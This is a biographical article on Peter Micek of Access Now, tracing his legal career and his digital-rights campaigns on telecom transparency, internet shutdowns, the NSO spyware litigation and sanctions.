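# Peter Micek, general counsel and UN policy manager at Access Now: a professional biography

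## Education, journalism and the move to Access Now

Peter Micek is an American lawyer who works on digital rights, meaning human rights such as privacy, free expression and access to information as they apply online. Based in New York, he is general counsel and UN policy manager at Access Now, an international non-profit that defends those rights. He also lectures part-time on internet governance at Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs (SIPA).

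Access Now's *Peter Micek, Esq*, an undated staff biography, lists him as general counsel and UN policy manager. The newest publication listed under the biography is a statement to a UN working group from 21 February 2025, so he held both posts up to about that month and probably still holds them in December 2026. UN Global Compact's *Peter Micek*, a speaker profile from 2024, and Berkman Klein Center's *Peter Micek*, a profile at Harvard's institute for research on the internet, both give his UN title as "UN Advocacy Manager". The duties in the 2024 profile match those in Access Now's biography almost word for word, so the two titles appear to refer to the same job.

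### Access Now and the UN Guiding Principles

Access Now was founded in 2009 as Access, and still used that name when Micek arrived. Its appeal to donors, *Help defend and extend the rights of communities and people at risk*, describes the organisation as "grassroots-to-global", working with local partners and stepping in where digital technology harms people's rights. Its work includes practical help, such as a 24-hour digital security helpline, and advocacy with governments, companies and the UN. It also makes grants, takes part in court cases and runs RightsCon, its conference on human rights and technology.

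In an older leaflet, Access Now divided its campaigning into five areas: privacy, freedom of expression, digital security, business and human rights, and "net discrimination", the unequal treatment of internet traffic by the companies that carry it. The leaflet also covers #KeepItOn, the coalition Access Now leads against internet shutdowns (deliberate cuts to internet or mobile service, usually ordered by a government). The coalition then had more than 180 partners in over 65 countries.

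Micek's early work was mostly on business and human rights, where the main standard is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist appointed by the UN Secretary-General to work on the subject, drafted the 31 principles, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011. They are divided into three parts, called pillars.

The first pillar is the state's duty to protect. A government must refrain from abusing people and also protect them from abuse by others on its territory, including companies. To do this, it must pass and enforce adequate laws, and investigate and punish violations.

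Companies also have a responsibility to respect human rights. A company should avoid infringing people's rights and should address any harm it causes or contributes to. It should also address harm that a business partner causes, if that harm is directly linked to the company's own operations, products or services. Under the Guiding Principles, a company should make a public commitment, have a process for putting right the harm it has caused, and carry out human rights due diligence. In due diligence, the company repeatedly assesses its effects on people's rights, acts on what it finds, checks whether the action worked, and tells the public how it is handling the problem. These responsibilities apply whether or not the local government is doing its part. Where local law conflicts with international human rights, the company should obey the law but look for ways to honour the rights as far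 as it can.

The last pillar is access to remedy for people whose rights a company has harmed. The Guiding Principles describe several places to seek it: courts, public bodies such as an ombudsman, and complaint procedures that companies run themselves. A remedy may be money, an apology, the restoration of what the person lost, or a guarantee that the harm will not happen again.

The Guiding Principles create no new obligations in international law. States are bound by the treaties they have already joined, and companies' responsibility is a standard of expected conduct that no court enforces as such. This is a weakness for a campaigning organisation, but the standard is still useful because critics can judge a company against it once the company has publicly endorsed it.

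Telecom companies are an awkward case for all three pillars because the government is so often the source of the harm. One example is the shutdown of Egypt's networks in January 2011, which Access raised with the mobile operator Vodafone at its shareholder meeting that year. A government that orders a shutdown is failing in its own duty. The operator that carries out the order still has a separate responsibility, which it can't meet merely by pointing to the order. Subscribers who lost service have a claim to a remedy but, in practice, may have nobody to bring it to.

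Access was applying the Guiding Principles to telecoms by spring 2012, when it launched its Telco Action Plan at the Stockholm Internet Forum. The plan set out ten steps for companies that want to operate with respect for human rights, expanding a five-step version from 2011. According to the legal news site JD Supra, it drew on the Guiding Principles and on those of the Global Network Initiative, a body in which technology companies and outside groups agree on standards for privacy and free expression. The law firm Foley Hoag advised on the drafting. Access therefore had a method for dealing with telecom companies before the first records of Micek's regular work there.

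### Journalism and law school in San Francisco

Micek comes from San Francisco. He studied political science and journalism at Northwestern University in Evanston, Illinois, and he held his media jobs and earned his law degree in San Francisco.

Nearly all the information on these years comes from short biographies on the websites of event organisers and Micek's employers. Five of them share whole sentences, including the closing remark that he "has no cats", which suggests that Micek or Access Now supplied a single text. Their agreement is therefore about as strong as evidence from one source, and the small differences between them are more informative.

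Micek worked on youth and ethnic media at New America Media for five years. Columbia SIPA's *Peter Micek* lists his employer as "New America Media/Pacific News Service". According to Wikipedia's *Pacific News Service*, New America Media was a subsidiary of Pacific News Service, a non-profit alternative news agency that Franz Schurmann and Orville Schell founded in 1969. Both organizations closed in 2017. Micek's seniority is less clear. In ITIF's *Peter Micek*, a speaker page from a Washington technology policy institute, he "led" the youth and ethnic media work, while in Columbia's version he "engaged in" it. Columbia's wording is safer because nothing else shows a job title or the size of a team.

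He was also web editor of *Your Call*, a daily programme on the San Francisco radio station KALW. ITIF's version and the University of Oklahoma College of Law's *Peter Micek* (2024) both mention that job. Access Now's current biography omits both it and New America Media, going from his law degree to his legal work.

Micek earned his law degree (JD) *cum laude* from the University of San Francisco School of Law. None of the biographies dates the degree or the media jobs. His five years at New America Media may have come before law school or overlapped with it, and the order in which the biographies list the two doesn't show which.

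As a student, he worked at the First Amendment Project, a non-profit law firm that James Wheaton founded in 1991. Its lawyers advise and represent journalists, documentary makers, artists, activists and others without charge. Micek helped to defend independent journalists there and worked on freedom of information lawsuits to make public bodies hand over records. He was not yet licensed to practise, so he would have worked under the firm's lawyers. This is his earliest known job that combined his two subjects.

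He was later admitted to the California and New York bars, also on unknown dates. The New York licence fits his later move there, but he could have obtained it before or after joining Access.

### "A Genealogy of Home Visits"

The one firm date from this part of Micek's life is 2010, when the *University of San Francisco Law Review* published his article *A Genealogy of Home Visits* in volume 44, issue 4 (Micek, 2010). The journal lists it under the keywords "genealogy" and "welfare".

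The title and keywords indicate that the visits are home visits by welfare officials to gather information about the people in each household. The subtitle describes a relentless search for information about individuals "without individual suspicion", a phrase from American search law. That law ordinarily requires officials to have a reason to suspect a particular person, and usually a warrant, before they search a home. A programme that visits every household in a group, whether or not anyone there has given cause for suspicion, departs from that rule but still collects detailed facts about each person. The title refers to this tension. In scholarly use, a genealogy is a history of how a present practice came about.

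Micek's biographies describe the article as "critiquing surveillance of at-risk communities". Access Now also calls the people it serves "at-risk".

The article establishes that Micek was interested in state surveillance, and in the people least able to refuse it, before his name appears in connection with Access. Within a few years, one of his main subjects was government access to the information that phone companies and internet firms hold about millions of people whom nobody suspects of anything. The two problems are similar, but the article concerns visits to people's homes, and its title and keywords don't mention technology.

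### Arrival at Access

Micek probably joined Access between mid-2012 and the first days of 2013. No biography gives the date, so this estimate is based on the publications the organisation lists under his name.

The oldest item in the archive attached to Access Now's *Peter Micek, Esq* is a press release of 20 July 2012, the only item from that year. The archive lists thirteen more from the first half of 2013 and the first days of July. A post of 4 January welcomes Yahoo's support for encrypted connections to its mail and messaging services, one of 25 January is about Pakistan's plans for a national censorship firewall, and one of 12 March is about telecom companies. The other ten date from 25 March to 5 July.

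Access Now's press release *Vodafone Challenged to Release Transparency Report* announced that the organisation and its partner FairPensions would use Vodafone's annual meeting to ask for a transparency report, a regular public account of the government demands for user data that a company receives. American mobile companies had just disclosed 1.3 million such requests for 2011, while Vodafone, with 371 million subscribers worldwide, had published no figure. The release quotes Brett Solomon, then executive director of Access, and the shareholder due to put the question was Louise Rouse. It does not mention Micek, so by itself it is weak evidence of his role.

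He may have drafted the release as a new member of staff, or Access may have attached his name to it afterwards. The archive mixes his own posts with joint letters and statements by the organisation, so a listing there doesn't prove that he wrote the item. The thirteen posts from the six months starting in January 2013 are stronger evidence that he was on staff. Any one of them might be misattributed, but many are about telecom companies and transparency reports, and together they look like the work of someone employed to follow those subjects.

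His starting position is unknown too. The earliest job title on record dates from June 2014, when Access Now quoted "Access Policy Counsel Peter Micek" the day Vodafone released figures on government requests. By 29 July he was "Senior Policy Counsel", according to Access Now's *Vodafone hears Access calls to go beyond transparency*, and was addressing the company's shareholders in London. Either Access promoted him that summer or it used the titles loosely. Policy counsel is the best guess for his starting position, though the title first appears some eighteen months after his first regular posts.

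Micek moved into legal management later. Personal Democracy's undated profile, *Peter Micek*, lists him as "Global Policy & Legal Counsel", which would fit between his policy jobs of 2014 and his present one. He was general counsel by 2019, when he appeared in the programme of the Texas festival SXSW. SXSW's *Peter Micek* also says he led the work on business and human rights, so he had taken on the organisation's legal operations while continuing the company campaigns.

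## Campaigns on telecom and internet companies from 2013

Access began to focus on telecom companies because of the 2011 communications shutdown in Egypt. On the evening of 27 January, two days after large protests began, Hosni Mubarak's government ordered the country's main internet providers and its three mobile operators, including Vodafone, to cut off service, and they promptly did. The next day the mobile operators said in short statements that their licences left them no choice, but they did not publish the licences.

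Access Now's *Telco Action Plan*, released in March 2012, describes the episode. The Egyptian government let voice calls resume on 29 January but made the operators send their customers pro-government text messages, with no indication of who had written or authorised them. Vodafone resisted a later request of this kind after consulting the American and British governments, and Egypt backed down. This is the most useful part of the story for campaigners because it suggests that the operators were freer to refuse than their statements implied.

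### What the two plans asked of operators

Under the Action Plan, an operator should start from a refusal. If a government wants to cut service, block content or see customer data, the operator should ask for the request in writing, with its legal basis and the name and title of the official making it, and insist on a valid court order or warrant. The next step depends on the law:

- If the request breaks local law or the operator's licence, the operator rejects it.
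- If the request is legal locally but conflicts with international human rights law, the operator assesses the harm to users and the risks of resisting, and lobbies against the request, alone or with others.
- If the operator does comply, it reads the request as narrowly as possible, keeps the restriction short, tells its users and publishes its response as far as the law allows.

Access allowed an exception for specific, credible threats to life or to employees' safety. It wanted operators to act well before a crisis by keeping "backdoor" access out of their licences, seeking terms that keep networks running in emergencies, and limiting the grounds on which a government can use a "kill switch". It also recommended complaint channels for users and independent assessment of the company.

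No source shows that Micek contributed to this document. It names no author and predates the earliest item in his archive by four months. In the Internet Governance Forum's *A Plan for Rights-Respecting Telecoms* (2012), the organisers of a workshop on the document credited a group of lawyers, campaigners and investor-relations specialists. The Access staff they listed were Brett Solomon and the policy director, Jochai Ben-Avie.

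The Telco Remedy Plan is his. Micek and Landale (2013), in *Forgotten Pillar*, took up the part of the UN Guiding Principles that they thought the industry had neglected, the duty to put harm right. Their ten steps begin with procedure. An operator should consider how victims could get a remedy before it enters a market, set up a complaint channel that people can use safely (in another country if necessary), and respond quickly. The other seven steps are possible remedies, in rising order of burden:

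- stop or change the harmful activity;
- interview staff and revise the policies involved;
- preserve evidence, which may help a victim later if the state denies its role;
- acknowledge the harm and apologise;
- submit to independent investigation or oversight;
- work with other operators on systemic abuses;
- compensate the victims, perhaps from an industry fund.

Leaving the country is a last resort because it also cuts off the people the operator is supposed to protect. Micek and Landale more strongly criticized companies that simply sell or spin off a controversial subsidiary, which leaves past victims with no remedy and makes the responsible party harder to find.

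Micek and Landale tested the plan on TeliaSonera, a Swedish operator. In 2012 Swedish journalists revealed that the company had given security agencies in several former Soviet countries direct access to its network, and reports linked that access to arrests of opposition members. The chief executive resigned after an outside law firm found no breach of law but faulted the company for entering Uzbekistan without due diligence. Micek and Landale gave TeliaSonera credit for new policies and outside reviews, but objected that these were internal improvements and that nobody could tell whether they had reached the people harmed. They wanted the company to contact victims who had come forward and offer compensation where needed. When TeliaSonera published its first transparency report in August 2014, Access Now noted that it did not help those victims because it covered surveillance requests from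 the company's two home countries.

Micek and Landale made a business case in the plan, arguing that complaint channels save companies money. They acknowledged that nobody had measured this in telecoms, and they relied on reports from other industries.

### Questions at shareholder meetings

Access questioned Vodafone's board at the company's annual meeting in July 2011 by standing in for a shareholder. Parker (2011) reported in *Vodafone faces pressure over Egypt protests* that Access wanted the company to sign up to an early version of the Action Plan. Access returned in 2012, with the backing of 10,000 supporters, to ask for a transparency report.

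Vodafone agreed eighteen months later, announcing in January 2014 that it would ask 25 governments for permission to publish the number of demands they made, according to Access Now's *Vodafone answers call for greater transparency worldwide*. In the meantime, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, had exposed mass surveillance in 2013, and Verizon and AT&T had promised reports that December under pressure from shareholders. CREDO Mobile, a small American operator, had published the first telecom report a week before Vodafone's announcement. Access had asked early, but its influence on Vodafone's decision can't be separated from that of these other events.

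Vodafone's *Law Enforcement Disclosure report* (2014), published on 6 June, covered demands for interception and communications data in 29 countries over the year to March 2014. It revealed that about six governments could connect to Vodafone's network directly. Ermert (2014), in *Vodafone and the number game*, called it the most extensive report by an operator so far but thought such figures were far from real transparency. Direct access is a good reason for that doubt, because a government that has it doesn't need to send requests that the company could count.

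At Vodafone's annual meeting on 29 July 2014, Micek spoke for the investment charity ShareAction. He asked what the company would do to end direct access, whether it would support reform of British surveillance law, and how it would protect customers from laws requiring bulk storage of their data. According to Access Now, the chairman, Gerard Kleisterlee, promised a submission to a public review of British surveillance law. On direct access, the company said only that it was studying ways to promote its position in each country.

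BT was less obliging when Micek put similar questions to its meeting earlier that month. According to Access Now's *BT: no transparency report in the foreseeable future*, the company answered that an official commissioner already provided enough transparency. That post gives his title as Senior Policy Counsel, so he held it some weeks before the Vodafone meeting.

The next year, Vodafone was asked whether it would speak up against "backdoors" and the weakening of encrypted services. The British prime minister, David Cameron, was suggesting at the time that no communication should be beyond the government's reach. According to Access Now's *Access pushes Vodafone to lead on digital security* (2015), Kleisterlee praised encryption and privacy but did not commit to defending access to encryption, and said governments and parliaments should decide the limits of interception. Access Now lists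 the post under Micek's name but does not identify who asked the question, so someone else may have asked it.

### The Transparency Reporting Index

Access began its Transparency Reporting Index, a public list of companies that publish transparency reports, in 2014. The index includes links and the years for which each company has released data, so anyone can see which companies have stopped publishing. No source shows who designed it. Micek's clearest connection is a short guide, Oribhabor and Micek's *The what, why, and who of transparency reporting* (April 2020). Access Now also lists the 2019 findings under his name.

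Access Now's *Going dark* found that only 12 of the 70 companies in the Index had published a report every year since their first, and that telecom companies lagged well behind internet companies. It named Vodafone among the companies that reported inconsistently, and concluded that governments should make reporting compulsory.

The figures do not fully support the headline. Access Now also put the share of companies that had failed to report continuously at 15.71%, or 11 of the 70, but its count of 12 regular reporters implies 58 failures, and it did not explain the discrepancy. The word "decline" could also mislead. *Mixed traditions* (Ballard and Parsons, 2022) used Access Now's count to show growth from two reporting companies in 2012 to 71 in 2020. Growth had stalled and many companies had let their reports lapse, which is a real problem but a different one from a shrinking list. In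 Nextgov's *Tech Companies Are Quietly Phasing Out a Major Privacy Safeguard* (2019), for example, the founder of the Internet Archive said his organisation had not compiled its figures for lack of time.

The current edition of Access Now's *Transparency Reporting Index* (2025) covers 85 companies, with data up to November 2024. That total isn't comparable with earlier ones because the index now includes companies that report only on their own content moderation, and it keeps inactive companies on the list. It now has data on Vodafone for every year from 2013 to 2024. The worst case of backsliding in Access Now's *Ten years of tracking transparency* (2025) is X, formerly Twitter, which released a report in September 2024 on the first half of 2021 and took down all the reports it had published since 2011 under its previous owners. The Global Network Initiative's *Exploring best practices for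 transparency reporting and user notice about government restrictions* (2026) noted that Access Now planned another update within a year.

### Letters to company boards

From 2016, Access Now could draw on scores from Ranking Digital Rights, a research project that had begun grading large internet and telecom companies on their published privacy and free expression policies. Google scored highest, with 65 out of 100. In *Access Now sends digital rights demands to 10 tech and telco chairs*, Micek and Gilbert (2016) announced letters to the chairs and chief executives of ten of these companies. Six more letters went out in June. Each company received its own recommendations, including what the fuller version from Access Now (2016) called "low-hanging fruit", such as a published policy against internet shutdowns.

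Six of the first ten companies replied by May 2016. In Access Now's *Tech titans respond to demands to improve transparency around privacy, free expression* (2016), Micek praised the six and named the four that had not replied: América Móvil, Bharti Airtel, Etisalat and Tencent. His title by then was Global Policy & Legal Counsel, so he took that title between mid-2014 and May 2016.

Access Now repeated the exercise, and from 2019 it asked each company for one priority improvement. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a London organisation, published the letters and tracked the replies.

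| Letters sent | Companies | Public replies |
|---|---|---|
| April and June 2016 | 16 | 12 |
| October 2019 | 24 | 10 |
| May 2021 | 26 | 12 |
| July 2022 | 14 | 6 by early September |

The 2016 figures come from Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Access Now sends digital rights demands to tech and telco firms*, the 2019 figures from Access Now's *Stepping up to the challenge*, and the last row from Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Access Now and Ranking Digital Rights ask for improvements from 14 major digital platforms* (2022). In 2021 only three companies met the deadline. Twelve eventually replied, half of them only after the centre also wrote to them (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2021). The list of companies changed each time, but asking for less after 2016 did not bring in more answers.

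Companies that replied did not necessarily change their policies. In 2019, some conceded gaps, while others pointed to what they already did. The most likely example of a real change is the South African operator MTN, which published its first transparency report in November 2020. Access Now's *Transparency reports* attributes this to "years of calls from civil society", which is plausible, though MTN had ignored the previous year's letter.

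Ranking Digital Rights (2026) ranked MTN second among 12 telecom companies, up from sixth, and América Móvil, silent in 2016 and 2019, third, up from seventh. Since 2022, nine of the 12 had become more transparent overall, but the companies had become less open about shutdowns and government censorship demands. In 2016, Access Now had thought a shutdown policy was an easy request.

### Guinea and Cameroon

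Access Now's posts on Guinea and Cameroon, both listed under Micek's name, treat government orders as a test of the companies that receive them.

In January 2016 Guinea's telecom regulator demanded subscriber data and a month of call records from the country's four main operators for a planned traffic-monitoring centre. The centre's stated purpose was to check the operators' revenue for tax. BuzzFeed News obtained the correspondence (*Phone Companies Fight Back Against West African Nation's Mass Surveillance Bid*, 2016). The regulator threatened fines of about $800 a day or criminal sanctions. Orange, MTN and Cellcom replied jointly that the plan had no legal basis and that they would withhold the data until there were clear guidelines backed by legislation. The fourth operator, Intercel, did not join the reply.

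On 27 January, Access Now's *Telcos find backbone, deny Guinea's request for users' data* celebrated the refusal and said it followed the Action Plan because the operators had tested the demand against human rights law, alerted outside groups, worked together and documented their response. But nine days later, Human Rights Watch's *Guinea* (2016) reported information that two of the three operators had agreed to comply.

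In February 2017, when the internet had been off in Cameroon's English-speaking regions for about a month, more than 25 organisations wrote to the heads of MTN, Nexttel and Orange there. According to Access Now's *Telcos urged to help stop Cameroon shutdown*, they wanted the companies to explain why and how they had cut service and to jointly resist any orders to do so. Orange (2017) answered in March that its subsidiary "complies with the local legislation" and, under its licence, obeys national security instructions. An Access Now submission to the UN supports part of this defence, citing a recorded call with a senior MTN executive which indicates that the government had made blocking a condition of the operators' licences.

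### "The law requires it"

Orange gave essentially the same answer as the Egyptian operators had in 2011, and Kleisterlee's remarks on encryption were similar. Micek's reply has to be pieced together from two of the texts under his byline, the 2013 Remedy Plan and the 2016 post on the letters.

Because a company chooses whether to sign a licence, Micek and Landale wanted it to study the terms beforehand, work with other operators to improve them, and reconsider entering a country where neither victims nor the company would have any leverage. Micek and Gilbert accepted that some laws limit what companies can disclose, but maintained that every recommendation in their letters was legal for the company receiving it. Micek and Landale also suggested that aggregated, anonymous statistics might get around some secrecy rules.

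This is a good answer to a company that cites the law as a reason for saying nothing, but much less help to a manager in Cameroon who has already signed the licence and received the order. The Guinea post makes the stronger argument that a company's duty to stand up for its customers is becoming customary international law, which binds states without a treaty. That goes well beyond the UN Guiding Principles, which create no new legal obligations.

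### Facebook's human rights policy

Facebook published a company-wide human rights policy in March 2021. Micek, by then general counsel, welcomed it as a necessary step but told the company, in Access Now's *Facebook human rights policy*, that "17 years is too long to wait for this basic declaration". He also raised the company's record on safeguarding data and respecting free expression. Access Now thought the policy's effect would depend largely on whether Facebook's leaders invested in carrying it out.

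In *Facebook's Answers to Questions about its Human Rights Policy* (2021), published on the international law blog Opinio Juris, Facebook said that it used the policy's principle on conflicts between law and human rights every day to assess government requests for data and removals, and that outside assessors checked its work every two years. Facebook received Access Now's next letter about the Ranking Digital Rights scores two months after the policy came out and did not reply.

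## General counsel: court cases, spyware and sanctions

Micek became general counsel sometime between May 2016 and 2019. Part of the job is in-house legal work, little of which is public. According to Access Now, his team manages legal risk to the organisation's programmes, working with the staff who run its helpline, grants and conference. Columbia SIPA describes this as keeping those operations safe while governments restrict civic groups online and offline.

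In the cases below, other people had sued, and Access Now intervened to support them, usually by filing an amicus brief (a "friend of the court" submission from someone who is not a party to the case). Micek's colleagues and outside lawyers did most of the arguing. Micek ran the legal team and sometimes spoke for it, but he did not necessarily draft any particular brief.

### The Togo shutdown

In August 2017, protesters in Togo began calling for a limit on presidential terms. An opposition party planned three days of marches from 6 September, and customers of two major operators, Togocel and Moov, lost internet access. Digital Watch's *ECOWAS* dates the shutdown to 5–10 September and a second one to 19–21 September. Seven Togolese organisations and a journalist, Houefa Akpedje Kouassi, sued the government in the court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), which hears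 human rights complaints against the bloc's member states. Amnesty International and Media Defence, a London legal charity, represented them. According to Media Defence's *Landmark Judgment*, the shutdown had stopped the plaintiffs from reporting on the protests.

Togo did not deny cutting the internet. It argued that hate speech and incitement were spreading and that it had feared a civil war. It also argued that the seven organisations could not sue because they were neither natural persons nor victims.

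In 2019, Access Now led a coalition of eight groups that asked to file an amicus brief, which Togo opposed. According to Access Now (2020), its lawyers Natalia Krapiva and Laura O'Brien, along with local counsel and other partners, persuaded the court to hear from the coalition, and two barristers helped without charge. The coalition argued that the shutdown broke regional and international law. It also asked the judges to consider the rights to work, health, education, scientific progress and cultural life, as well as free expression.

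The ECOWAS Court ruled for the plaintiffs on 25 June 2020. In its *Judgment* (2020), the court first held that the organisations could sue, because a legal person can hold a right to free expression. It then held that internet access, though not strictly a fundamental right, is a "derivative right". Because people use the internet to express themselves, a state must protect access as it protects expression, and may interfere only under a law that specifies the grounds. Togo could not point to such a law, so the court found that the shutdown violated Article 9 of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights.

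The court ordered Togo to pay each of the eight plaintiffs two million CFA francs (about $3,400 at the time), to keep it from happening again, and to pass laws protecting free expression. As Access Now's general counsel, Micek congratulated Togolese civil society and said the court had declared that "digital rights are human rights".

The ruling is narrower than that suggests. The judges wrote that the national security argument "has merit" and rejected it because Togo had no law to rely on, whereas Access Now's *ECOWAS Togo court decision* reported that they had found it unpersuasive. Access Now also reported that the judges had found there was no emergency, but this was the plaintiffs' claim, and the court made no clear finding on it. The judges also refused, without giving reasons, to condemn a draft law that would have let the government cut the internet whenever it wished.

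A government could conclude from the ruling that it only needs a statute to order a shutdown. Access Now acknowledged that the court had not considered whether Togo's shutdown was necessary or proportionate. But it read the order, fairly, as telling Togo to legislate in line with international human rights standards, which allow only the least intrusive measure that would work.

The coalition's influence on the result was probably small. The judges called the amicus briefs "instructive" but said the parties had already addressed the issues adequately. Some of the coalition's broader argument succeeded later in another case. Toussi (2025) reported that in May 2025 the same court found that Senegal's 2023 shutdowns had violated the rights to assembly and to work as well as free expression. Getting governments to comply with such rulings is harder. Leigh Day's *Togo Protest* quotes the court's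 president, Edward Asante, as saying that enforcement is up to the member states, which need the political will to do it.

Access Now made similar filings elsewhere. In August 2018, according to its own announcement, it supported plaintiffs challenging the shutdown in Cameroon's English-speaking regions. It had already written to the operators there. It also filed a brief on Indonesia's 2019 shutdowns in Papua and West Papua. A Jakarta court ruled those shutdowns unlawful three weeks before the Togo judgment. In September 2021, according to Access Now, it joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Open Net Association in asking the ECOWAS Court to overturn Nigeria's ban on Twitter.

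### NSO Group and the WhatsApp lawsuit

NSO Group is an Israeli company that sells governments Pegasus, spyware that is secretly installed on a device to monitor its user. In February 2019, rights groups wrote to Novalpina Capital, a private equity firm that was buying a stake in NSO from the investor Francisco Partners. Amnesty International's *Open letter to Novalpina Capital, CC* (2019) asked the firm to respond publicly to documented abuses of Pegasus. Novalpina answered that it supported the UN Guiding Principles.

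Access Now, Amnesty and several other groups replied on 15 April in Human Rights Watch's *Joint Open Letter to Novalpina Capital, CC* (2019), welcoming the commitment and pressing the firm to deliver on it. Access Now lists this second letter under Micek's name, though organisations signed it. On 15 May, Novalpina promised "a new benchmark for transparency and respect for human rights", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Novalpina Capital's reply to NGO coalition letter (15 April 2019)* (2019). The day before, Access Now had told people to update WhatsApp because attackers could use a flaw in it to install spyware.

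WhatsApp sued NSO that October in federal court in California. According to Space War's *WhatsApp sues Israeli firm NSO over cyberespionage* (2019), WhatsApp accused NSO of trying to infect about 1,400 devices, and its head said the targets included more than 100 human rights defenders and journalists.

NSO first argued that it could not be sued over this because it had acted as an agent of foreign governments and therefore shared the immunity of foreign officials doing their official work. The trial judge disagreed in July 2020, and NSO appealed. Access Now, the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) and other groups filed an amicus brief that December (CPJ, 2026). A win for NSO could have given the same protection to any company that sells surveillance tools to states.

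The appeals court ruled against NSO in November 2021. Insurance Journal's *US Court Rejects Israeli Firm's Immunity From Facebook Suit Over Malware* (2021) reported that Judge Danielle Forrest considered it an "easy case" because licensing Pegasus and providing technical support did not shield a private company from liability. The US Supreme Court dismissed NSO's further appeal in January 2023, according to Lawfare's *Unpacking WhatsApp's Legal Triumph Over NSO Group*.

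The case then went ahead on its merits, as Rijo (2026) recounts in *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*. In December 2024, Judge Phyllis Hamilton found that NSO had violated federal and Californian computer misuse laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. In May 2025, a jury awarded $444,719 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages. That October, Hamilton cut the punitive award to nine times the compensation, about $4 million, but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp or its users.

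NSO appealed in November, calling the outcome "catastrophic" for the company (Smalley, 2025). Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal, partly because she thought it was unlikely to succeed (Mealey's, *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit*, 2025).

Access Now led ten other organisations in a new brief on 20 May 2026. Access Now's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) addresses only whether the injunction serves the public interest. Lawyers from Baker & Hostetler represented the groups, and Micek is not among the counsel.

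NSO has long maintained that Pegasus helps police and intelligence agencies fight crime and protect national security. On appeal, it warned that agencies would "go dark" without such tools, unable to monitor suspects who use encryption. The groups replied that agencies have access to more information than ever, that encryption also protects the American government, and that NSO is itself a security threat. They cited reports of Pegasus on American diplomats' phones and the 2021 US decision to put NSO on a trade blacklist.

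NSO also claims that its customers catch activists and journalists only incidentally, and that it investigates misuse. The groups' best evidence against the first claim is that someone infected the phones of thirty Thai pro-democracy protesters just before major protests, timing that would be unlikely if the targets were criminals. The groups also pointed out that NSO has sometimes said it lacks the data to identify misuse and at other times said it can check, while an employee told a journalist that the company gets an immediate report of every phone hacked.

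Much of this evidence comes from Access Now, Amnesty and the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. Access Now and Amnesty are campaigning against NSO, so a judge might discount their findings. In response, the brief cites security updates that Google and Samsung have issued based on Amnesty's technical work. The claim that the injunction is necessary to protect activists has a separate problem, because the injunction covers only WhatsApp and NSO can look for other ways into a phone.

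Even on WhatsApp, the ban has been hard to enforce. In June 2026, WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, attributing 23 new accounts and a series of malicious links to NSO. She refused on 16 October. WhatsApp had relied on one Meta investigator, who did not disclose how he had connected the accounts to NSO. Hamilton ruled that WhatsApp had not proved a violation by "clear and convincing evidence", but she did not find that NSO had obeyed the injunction.

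Krapiva, now Access Now's senior tech-legal counsel, told Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, that revealing detection methods would help NSO and other attackers, and that requiring it would "lead to complete impunity for the spyware industry". Apple gave a similar reason when it dropped its case against NSO in 2024. This worry is reasonable, but so is the judge's concern that she could not check the attribution herself. NSO's appeal was still open in August 2026, when the company filed a reply on legal fees, according to MLex's *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation* (2026).

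### Encryption and lawyers

Micek's interest in encryption is partly professional. A January 2021 post in Access Now's archive argues that attorney-client privilege depends on encryption and that lawyers should fight for it. Privilege lets clients speak to their lawyers in confidence and may keep a conversation out of court, but it doesn't stop someone from secretly reading a message. A lawyer whose opponent is a government with spyware therefore needs technical protection as well.

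Another post, from July 2021, is about the surveillance of protesters and the lawyers who represent them. According to Access Now, it joined an amicus brief in March 2024 opposing Nevada's request that a court stop Meta from offering end-to-end encryption on Messenger to users under 18. The groups in the NSO appeal also listed lawyers' conversations with clients among the things encryption protects.

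### Sandvine in Belarus

Francisco Partners, the investor that had sold its stake in NSO, also owned Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network equipment. Belarus shut down the internet around its presidential election in August 2020, and on 3 September Access Now said that Sandvine's technology had probably helped it do so. The equipment performs deep packet inspection, which examines data as it crosses a network and can slow or block particular sites and apps. Operators also use it for routine traffic management, so a seller can plausibly describe it as an ordinary product.

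Sandvine stopped supporting its products in Belarus within two weeks. Access Now called that necessary but "deeply insufficient" because the abuses had already happened. The buyer also keeps the equipment when support ends.

A week later, Access Now, CPJ, EFF and two security researchers, Ron Deibert and Christopher Parsons, asked California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, to investigate whether Sandvine and Francisco Partners had broken the law through their contracts with Belarus. Micek's role is clearer here than in most of the court cases. According to Columbia SIPA's page, he called for a federal investigation of both companies and questioned whether Sandvine's business ethics committee was effective.

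As in the Novalpina letters, campaigners treated the investor as responsible too, because an owner can replace a company's managers and decide which customers it accepts. Novalpina's promise shows the limit of this approach, since an owner can endorse the UN Guiding Principles without changing what the company sells.

### Sanctions and general licenses

Access Now wanted Sandvine, a Western company, to stop supplying a repressive state, but on sanctions it has mostly wanted companies to be able to keep serving people who live under repressive governments.

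Sanctions forbid companies and individuals from doing certain kinds of business with a government, a firm or a whole territory. A broad ban can cover an email account or an app download as well as an oil contract. Companies that break the rules risk heavy penalties, so some block every user in a sanctioned territory, even from services that the law allows. A general license from the US Treasury reduces that risk by permitting transactions that sanctions would otherwise forbid. A company that meets the terms can rely on it without applying for its own license.

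Crimea is the earliest sanctions example in Micek's archive. The United States sanctioned the region after Russia annexed it in 2014, and the restrictions affected Google's ability to offer Gmail there. On 22 May 2015, US agencies eased the rules to allow exports of communications technology, and Access Now welcomed the change.

On 20 May 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Access Now published a coalition letter asking Boris Johnson's government not to disrupt internet access in Russia or Belarus. By 1 June the government had acted to protect the flow of information, and Access Now said the government had listened to civil society. The timing is consistent with the letter having had an influence, but twelve days is short for a change in sanctions rules, and officials may already have been working on it. Micek's own argument about Russia was practical: "When you cut them off from American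 tech, they will find alternatives." The likely alternatives are local services, which are easier for the Russian state to monitor.

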